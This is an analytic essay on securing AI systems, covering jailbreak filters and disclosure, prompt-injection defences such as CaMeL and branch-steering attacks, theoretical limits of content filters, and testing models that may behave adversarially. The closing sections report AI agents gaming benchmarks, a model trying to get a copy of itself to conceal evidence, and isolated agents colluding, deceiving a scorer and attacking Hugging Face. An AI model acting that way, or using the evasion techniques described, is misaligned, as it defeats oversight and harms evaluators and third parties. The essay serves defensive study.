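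Their main advice to defenders is to hide from attackers which layer blocked them. A refusal should look the same whether it comes from a filter or from the model. Every prompt should go through all the layers, even after one has flagged it, because otherwise a quick refusal reveals that the first filter blocked the prompt. Developers should also train their filters on private data and not make them, or closely similar filters, available to the public, so that practicing on a substitute system is less useful to attackers.

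This advice is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because a defender can assume that the attacker knows how the filters work and still not reveal how far each attempt got. For example, a login page that reports only "wrong username or password" hides nothing about its design, but it stops a stranger from finding the username first and then the password.

However, blocking requests can also leave honest users with answers from a weaker model. When Anthropic blocks a request to Fable 5, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Telling users lets a programmer know why a weaker model answered, but it also lets an attacker know that a filter was responsible.

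### Closing the gap

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for every user at once. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 by training a new filter to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this single filter as the fix that ended an 18-day standoff. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extremely strong. Access returned on 1 July, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model.

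The repair was quick, but it may have achieved little. The new filter passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. It also flags more innocent requests during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders, and after the restoration she complained again of "trigger-happy guardrails". She was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique, but apparently right that defenders would be left with a weaker model.

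The 99% figure also covers only one technique. AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google, by contrast, says such problems need long-term work. OpenAI fixed jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but AISI expected to find more like them. Developers can probably block a known jailbreak quickly, but there is much less reason to think that this also stops similar ones.

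Speed matters most when new jailbreaks are hard to find. Suppose that an attacker searches for a time $s$, uses the resulting jailbreak until the developer closes it after a time $t$, and then starts again. The share of the time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

$$\frac{t}{s+t}.$$

If an attacker takes 30 days to find each working attack and the developer takes two days to repair the flaw, the attacker has access about 6% of the time. If repairs take 30 days, this rises to 50%. But AISI's experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5. An attacker who could do that every time would have access 89% of the time, even if each repair took two days. A repair that also blocks related attacks helps more than a faster one, because it makes the next search longer.

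Patching and monitoring also support each other. If a patch leaves a jailbreak working 1% of the time, an attacker can repeat it until it works. But if each failure carries a 5% chance of a ban, the attacker has only a 17% chance of succeeding before a given account is banned.

### Rating jailbreaks and reporting them

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. (The letters stand for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.) Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

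- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different tasks or targets it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack;
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the first score is zero, the rating stops at CJS-0. On Anthropic's account of Amazon's bypass, it would probably have stopped there.

Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. SecurityBrief New Zealand explains that the same answer would score nothing today because existing scanners and models can already find the flaw.

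Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is a sensible way for a developer to decide what to fix first, but it is less suitable for deciding how much risk the public should accept. If every developer compares its model with its rivals' models, all the models can become more dangerous while each new jailbreak scores close to zero.

The draft does guard against some underrating by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in common software, if the developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses. The last case is Felten's worry about harmless failures, and it is a good reason for a developer to record jailbreaks that score zero.

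A scale is of little use if nobody reports the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that outsiders often have no safe way to do so. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google sends people to its feedback buttons, which have no place to describe a method. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can forbid them to discuss a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. The agreement may also stop them from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness.

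The developers also grade the reports themselves, and they have a reason to grade low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules, accept reports all year round, share data with one another, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. They propose that an independent clearinghouse later grade each report, warn every affected developer and the government at once, and allow a limited time for repairs before anyone publishes. They model the clearinghouse on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026 academics released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

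Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose work is finding jailbreaks, so both authors have an interest in better treatment for people who report them. Still, Anthropic has already adopted part of the plan. Its new programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 does not require a secrecy agreement, and researchers can warn other companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay researchers or cover jailbreaks related to weapons.

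Defense One (2026) reports that the open letter asked the government for something similar, with transparent enforcement and enough time for companies to fix problems. Anthropic had no time in June because the order took effect immediately. A grace period makes sense for a bypass that gives attackers little help. If a jailbreak is already helping criminals attack a power grid, it makes more sense to suspend the model before fixing the problem. A developer can do this within hours if it has not released the model for download.

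### When one success is enough

The attacker's advantage is greatest when attempts are private and take little time or money, the method can be reused, and nobody can undo the harm. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent can save a complete answer to disk, and no ban or patch will remove it. If they developed the jailbreak on a downloaded model, the company running the target model may never have seen the failed attempts. A prompt injection that gets an agent to email a patient's medical records to a stranger doesn't have to be reusable, because the first success does the harm. In such cases, a defender should take the chance of a single success very seriously.

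The attacker's advantage is much smaller when the harm takes many steps or the victim can reverse it. A criminal who needs a model's help for three weeks to break into a company has to keep the jailbreak working and avoid detection for all that time. A stolen password is of little use if its owner changes it within the hour. Fixing a jailbreak also protects almost nobody if it produces only what a free model would have written.

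On the public evidence, the Fable 5 bypass was easy to reuse, since anyone can ask a model to fix code, but it gave attackers almost nothing new. Researchers reported it within days, and Anthropic blocked it within weeks. The bypass seems a poor reason to take the model away from everyone, including people using it to repair software. The government may have had evidence that it did not publish. If that evidence had shown that an intelligence service could use Fable 5 as freely as Mythos 5, an immediate suspension would have been much easier to defend, because attackers could have broken into a power company and done damage before Anthropic trained another filter.

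## Can a system be made secure by design instead of by testing?

A system can be made secure by design against some kinds of attack. Engineers can build an AI agent so that text planted in an email cannot control what the agent does, however cleverly the attacker words it. Nobody knows how to build a chatbot that is guaranteed never to give a harmful answer.

Anthropic closed the Fable 5 bypass with a filter for one technique, and the next technique may need another filter. Security engineers prefer to remove a whole class of attacks at once, as they did with SQL injection. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command written in the language SQL. An attacker can type a surname followed by a command of their own, such as one that lists every customer's password. The website could screen out suspicious surnames, but attackers would keep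 looking for ones the screen missed. Programmers can instead use parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname to the database separately. The database never runs the surname as a command, so programmers know the attack will fail without testing every possible surname.

### What a security proof covers

Cryptography is the model for this kind of argument. Cryptographers first state what an attacker can see, how much computing the attacker has, and what counts as breaking the cipher. They then try to prove that

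$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}\text{ breaks the cipher}]\le\varepsilon$$

for every attacker $\mathcal{A}$ that runs for at most time $t$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny probability. "Every" includes attackers whose methods nobody has thought of yet, which no test can cover.

A typical security proof for a cipher shows how to turn any program that breaks the cipher into one that solves a hard mathematical problem, such as factoring the product of two large prime numbers. Mathematicians have spent decades looking for a fast way to factor such numbers without finding one, so the cipher is probably safe.

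The proof covers only what its assumptions mention. A large quantum computer could find the primes quickly, and a cipher that relied on them would fail even though the proof contained no mistake. The proof also does not cover a thief who copies the key from an employee's laptop, or a programmer who implements the cipher wrongly. Anderson's survey of bank frauds found that lapses like these caused most of the damage.

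### Data and instructions in one stream

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned programmers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect a similar cure for prompt injection. He argues that a database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. But a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV containing a hidden line that says to approve the applicant, the model has no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's. Training can make the model more likely to follow the recruiter's instruction, but cannot guarantee it.

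In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks that prompt injection may never go away. He advises developers to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do. One rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would have no tools that a stranger shouldn't use. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

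### CaMeL reads an email

An assistant with so few privileges would not be much help with email. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, suggested dividing the work between two large language models (LLMs). A privileged model plans the work and uses tools without ever reading outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

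Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Let the email also contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. CaMeL then works like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a fixed reminder to that address.
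2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and may try to obey the hidden instruction. But it has no means of forwarding anything, and the program accepts only an email address from it.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email. Before sending the reminder, it checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If it doesn't recognise the address, it asks the user.

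Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities. They record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

Let $u$ be the user's request and $d$ all the untrusted text that the agent reads. The plan $P(u)$ depends only on the request, and so

$$\text{actions}(u,d)\in\text{Paths}(P(u))\quad\text{for every }d,$$

where $\text{Paths}(P(u))$ is the set of action sequences that the plan allows. This property, called control-flow integrity, holds for an email in any wording or language. It would hold even if the quarantined model obeyed every instruction it read. An adaptive attacker, who beat most of the twelve defences by rewording, gains nothing here from finding better words.

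The attacker could still make the quarantined model return a false address for Bob. The fixed plan would then send the reminder to that address, so CaMeL also needs the tags and the policy.

### What the guarantee costs

The planner has to write its program before the email is read, so it cannot handle some ordinary requests. For example, it cannot plan for "do whatever my boss asks in her latest message", because the actions are specified in the message.

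In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that several agents carry out together. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners seem to lose less. But the agents ran without any policies, so these figures include only the loss from committing to a fixed plan.

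Policies can reduce performance much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning them on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo's banking simulation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an undefended agent on AgentDojo, which seems generous given that result. People also have to write the policies and approve exceptions, and Willison worries that people who see too many approval requests will start agreeing to all of them.

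The drawbacks are greatest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner must foresee what might appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for each likely situation, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo. Even so, their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents.

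### Cheaper designs for narrower jobs

Many agents don't need CaMeL's flexibility. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to apply the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What planted text can still do |
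|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading outside text | Change the details, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
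| Dual LLM | The planner moves outside text around without reading it | Corrupt the text that the planner moves |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

A company should choose a pattern by looking at what an attacker could still do under it. For example, an assistant that tidies a user's files might commit in advance to running one command that finds files and another that moves them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a planted instruction could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Under the map-reduce pattern, a separate model would read each file and return only a category, so a malicious file could affect only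 where the assistant put that file.

None of this makes an agent secure for every task, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a general-purpose agent with reliable guarantees from current language models. A customer-service bot with six permitted actions is much easier to protect than an assistant that can do anything its owner can.

### Attacks that stay within the plan

An attacker who can't add a step to an agent's plan can try to influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Suppose the plan tells a web-browsing agent to close any cookie notice that appears. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this attack branch steering. Control-flow integrity held because the agent never left its plan.

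In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 101 tasks to measure the problem. Attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a plain dual-LLM agent, only slightly below the 94.4% against an agent with no special design. The team then made the planner specify in advance which sites, tools and values each branch could use, and had ordinary software check every outgoing request. All 199 attacks on the new design failed, and it completed 97% as many ordinary tasks as the plain dual-LLM agent.

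That is a big improvement, but a language model writes the limits and could make them too loose. The benchmark would not reveal this, because Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke those limits. They also assumed that attackers know the design but can't see or adapt to the particular plan.

Guarantees can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. They then asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The planner added a step to the plan, and the messaging agent emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

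The fix is to send instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query separates them. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. But GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence, so those attacks were probably too weak to test the design well. The argument that untrusted text can no longer reach any agent's planner is better evidence than these results.

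Garby and colleagues describe a less obvious way CaMeL's tags can fail, in which a program reveals a secret by not taking a step. In a simplified version, the program starts with a note that the customer is rich and changes it only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the note stays the same, so CaMeL doesn't tag it as derived from the balance. The program can then email the note to anyone, revealing that the balance is high.

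They found another leak in the code around the interpreter. This code reruns a program after a policy has blocked it. Whether a run is blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest. A four-digit PIN would take 14 runs. To exploit either leak, an attacker would first have to influence the program. CaMeL is meant to prevent that, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. A user who pastes in text from a malicious website would break that assumption.

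Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language to close such gaps, and used software to check their security proof. The proof shows that the probabilities of a program's public outputs don't depend on the secret, though whether the program finishes may reveal something about it. This holds even for programs that the model writes while the agent is running. An agent built in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because a programmer can deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted.

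Companies have begun to adopt designs of this kind. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use one called FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and keeps track of the labels as the agent works. In an example from Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, a stranger uses a bug report in a public code repository to ask a coding assistant to copy information from a private repository into a public comment. A rule against putting private data in public comments would block this even if the assistant believed the stranger.

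Garby and colleagues note that FIDES deliberately does not track what a secret reveals through the choices a program makes. Microsoft, which has a product to promote, says that most agents in use still rely on a defensive prompt or a handwritten list of permitted actions.

### Why harmful answers are different

CaMeL's rules concern where data came from and where it may go, and software can check both without understanding the text. But whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning, who will read it and what they already know, and nobody has written a definition of "harmful" that a computer can check exactly. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it doesn't protect against a user who wants to make a poison.

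Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make three arguments that no filter can solve this problem completely. The first applies to filters that try to judge what a computer program would do. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks any program it can't verify, though such a filter would block many harmless programs.

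Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It concerns a filter that sees only the model's reply, and it needs three assumptions:

- the model can put its reply into any reversible code that the user describes;
- the user may know a code that the filter does not;
- a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

Under these assumptions the filter must allow every reply or none, because any harmless sentence could have a forbidden meaning in some code. For example, a user and a model could agree that "The weather is lovely today" stands for a step in a recipe for a nerve agent. A filter that cannot rule out such codes would have to block every reply.

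In practice, the user has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that also checks the prompt, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, may detect the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem does not cover such filters.

The third argument covers them too, because it needs no code. A user can split a forbidden task into innocent parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. In symbols, the forbidden result is

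$$w=S(e_1,\dots,e_n),$$

where the filter would allow every part $e_i$ and the user knows the structure $S$ that joins them. For example, a user might ask for an email inviting staff to download an attachment, a program that records keystrokes in a file, and a program that sends a file to another computer. Together they make a tool for stealing passwords.

Splitting a task to get around a filter works only if the user knows how to divide the task and put the pieces together. Someone could get every letter of a recipe from a chatbot, but they would need the recipe to put the letters in order. Splitting helps an experienced programmer more than a novice who wants a weapon, so it is a weaker objection to filters meant mainly to stop novices.

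### A model built to defeat its filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove a different kind of limit. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. One type asks for

$$r^{2^t}\bmod n,$$

the remainder after squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and dividing by $n$, which is the product of two secret primes.

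In a small example of the puzzle, the primes are 7 and 11, so $n=77$, and the task is to square the number 2 ten times. Someone who knows only the 77 has to do all ten squarings, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and anyone who knows the primes can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by $(7-1)(11-1)=60$, which is 4. The answer is then $2^4=16$. With enormous primes and a billion squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but everyone else faces a long calculation that extra processors are not thought to speed up.

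An attacker can encrypt a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, and hide both the puzzle and the encrypted request in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. For instance, "big" could stand for a 1 and "large" for a 0. The model recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

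The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal activity. The speed gap is realistic, since Anthropic's latest filters add little computation. But those filters also use the model's internal activity, which the theorem assumes a filter cannot do.

The bigger limitation is that the theorem proves only that some model can defeat every such filter. Ball and colleagues construct one that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They concede that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to be real. In 2016, for example, a thief used one to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. The theorem is a good reason not to trust a filter with every possible model, but it does not show that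 the filters on an ordinary chatbot must fail.

Two further versions of the theorem cover slower, more powerful filters, but they assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key the attacker can use. A fourth theorem covers filters on the model's replies, including filters with more computing power than the model. Its proof also relies on its own definition of harm, under which a reply is harmful because of a message locked inside it. That definition might fit a business plan whose damage appears only years later. It fits a bomb recipe poorly, because a reader has to be able to follow the recipe, which lets a filter recognise it.

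Glukhov and colleagues suggest relying more on traditional security measures, such as monitoring users and controlling access. A computer can check exactly whether an account is on an approved list, but not whether an answer is harmful. Anthropic controlled access this way when it limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. The check can keep out unapproved accounts, but it can't stop an approved user from misusing an answer or a thief from logging in with a stolen password.

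## What changes when the system under test may itself be the adversary?

The tester can no longer treat test results as a sample of ordinary behaviour. In the best-known example, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode until the test was over. Regulators could not have learned how much the cars emitted on the road by running more tests of the same kind.

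*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that an AI system might come to do the same without anyone programming it to. The paper adds that the system need not be conscious or have real desires, as long as it behaves as if it were reasoning strategically. Researchers often write that an agent "wants" or "believes" something, and these words need not imply more than such behaviour.

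### From attackers to assumptions

Yudkowsky argued for applying the security mindset to AI in two dialogues from 2017. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral points out that an attacker can find rare faults that random inputs would never hit. But she thinks the attacker's search matters more than the hostility behind it. Any process that selects strongly for certain outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. A powerful AI runs such a search whenever it looks for the best way to reach a goal, so the argument could apply even to an AI that isn't hostile.

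Yudkowsky also distinguishes the security mindset from what he calls ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A paranoid programmer who fears that a thief will read the password file might hide the file, encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. Hiding seven keys would add little, because a thief who can read the whole disk can probably read all seven. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but cannot turn back into the password. The programmer then no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

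Yudkowsky's AI example is a system that improves itself overnight, unsupervised. When someone told him that dangerously fast improvement seemed unlikely, he replied that the design shouldn't depend on that guess, and that the system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set amount until a programmer approves more. This removes the assumption about speed but adds one about the measurement, which may be no safer if the system can influence what it measures. Yudkowsky grants that it is better to rely on two true assumptions than on one false one.

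His other dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is closer to the subject of benchmarks. Coral complains that companies fix the faults that show up in ordinary testing, then release a product whose remaining holes appear only when something searches for them. She thinks designers must build robustness in from the start, and that this adds at least two years or 50% to development time, whichever is less. She concedes that ordinary testing is sensible for a product that handles no money, holds no valuable data and can't injure anyone. The dialogue gives no data for the figures, and he wrote Coral's opponent to lose the argument.

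*AI safety mindset*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, acknowledges that the comparison with computer security is imperfect, because an AI should not be an adversary if all goes well. Its main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a numerical reward. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, imagined that people would train the agent by controlling its reward. His student Nick Hay and others pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the reward signal. AIXI would then be working as defined, since it is defined to do whatever brings the most reward.

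To put this in symbols, let $U(x)$ be the reward for a plan $x$. A designer who expects the system to choose the well-behaved plan $x_0$ is claiming that

$$U(x_0)\ \ge\ U(x)\quad\text{for every plan } x \text{ that the system can find.}$$

Tests of a few thousand plans can't establish a claim about every plan, just as a benchmark can't find the worst input available to an attacker. A more capable system also finds more plans, so the claim may hold for one model and fail for the next. AIXI is only a warning, because nobody can build a system that would need unlimited computing power.

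### Is machine learning like computer security?

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that intuitions from computer security are poor guides to machine learning. Reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually breaks it, while neural networks often keep working after comparable changes. He also thought that most work on giving AI good values involves no adversary. Attackers adapt to a security filter, so one that stops 99% of new attacks may soon stop almost none. But he argued that a training method that produced an AI with good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution, because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it.

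Pope accepted that users attack models, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary if somebody built one. He advised people not to build one. *Useful does not mean secure* quotes a similar rule, that people should never end up facing a superhuman adversary. The two sides therefore have much the same goal, but disagree about how hard it is to reach.

Critics replied that training is itself a search for whatever scores well, so the people who choose what to reward need to ask what else might score well. Kovařík and colleagues describe a search that produced behavior resembling cheating, without any intent to deceive. Researchers breeding digital organisms wanted to avoid fast reproduction, so they checked each organism's reproduction rate during particular test periods. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the tests and quickly the rest of the time.

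Pope seems right that the training process is not an adversary, and a method that worked 99% of the time would be very valuable. But a company that used it would still need to know whether its own model was one of the failures. Suppose 1% of models turn out bad. If a safety test catches nine in ten of those, a pass lowers the chance that the company's model is bad from 1% to about 0.1%. If bad models recognise the test and always pass, the chance stays at 1%. The security mindset may therefore be more useful for judging a finished model than for predicting which training methods will work.

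Another complaint is that people in security notice failures more than successes. An expert who dismissed a real danger is remembered longer than one who raised a false alarm, so experts have a reason to list every possible failure. One critic believed that AI researchers do this too, and that an experiment showing a feared training failure drew more attention than a more realistic one in which the failure vanished. A defender of the security mindset answered that the habits of security professionals have no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

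The complaint is a good reason to ask how many runs went well for each one that went badly. It is weaker when the question is whether a failure can happen at all, because one well-documented case is enough to show that it can.

### When cheating is easier than solving

Abdelnabi and colleagues treat a test as a system that an agent can attack. They illustrate this with BrokenBench, an imaginary benchmark for agents that look for security flaws. Each program runs inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, and has one known flaw. The agent has to name the type of flaw, find the faulty function and write code that exploits it. The answers are on the same computer, outside the container. An agent good enough to find subtle flaws might find one in the container instead, read the answers and score 100% without studying any of the programs.

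They conclude that a test environment has to be more secure than the software the agent is supposed to break. If the target is a cryptographic library that experts have checked for years, and the benchmark runs on an average Linux machine, the machine is much easier to attack. Most benchmarks assume that the agent will attempt the intended task, which is a poor assumption when the test is meant to measure how well the agent finds unintended ways in.

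Real benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents exploited every task in some well-known benchmarks. The auditors had encouraged the agents to cheat, so the audit shows that the tasks could be exploited, but not that agents would exploit them unasked. In another benchmark, on finding obscure facts online, some agents began to recognise that they were being tested after processing about 30 million tokens, and searched the web for the benchmark's specification.

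A tester can catch a cheating agent with a canary, a random value hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If the value appears in the agent's answer, the agent has looked there, and the tester should discard the score. A missing canary doesn't prove that the agent was honest, because it could have read the answer key without repeating the value. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also recommend isolating the agent with hardware, keeping the answer key under separate access rights, and monitoring the agent from outside its environment.

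They suggest checking the environment by giving an agent a budget and telling it to cheat. If the agent spends $10,000 without breaking the environment, and honest agents can solve the tasks for less, a high score probably reflects real ability. They call this a coarse measure. It has the same weakness as any unsuccessful red-teaming campaign, since next year's agent might break the same environment for $100.

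An agent can get a false score without cheating. In another BrokenBench example, the agent writes a buggy test program. The program crashes, the agent attributes the crash to the target, and the benchmark credits the agent with finding a flaw that exists only in the test program.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's cheating made this almost impossible. Time horizon is a widely used measure of AI ability. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

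METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated those attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
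|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester leaves out the four cheating attempts. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so these tasks would be longer than the model's horizon under the first rule, shorter under the second and equal to it under the third.

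METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success is probably much too generous, because finding a flaw in a test does not show that a model can do several weeks of engineering. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can change how often a model cheats. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

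METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had told METR about incidents that its monitoring caught inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that monitoring that caught these incidents would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

Monitors that catch blatant cheating might still miss a careful attempt. METR says it could become more concerned about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better, and METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which.

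METR's independence was also limited. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The following month, agents in an OpenAI test attacked a real company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of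 them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, because the benchmark mistakenly included flaws that could not be used to break into the software. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce valid flags anyway, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

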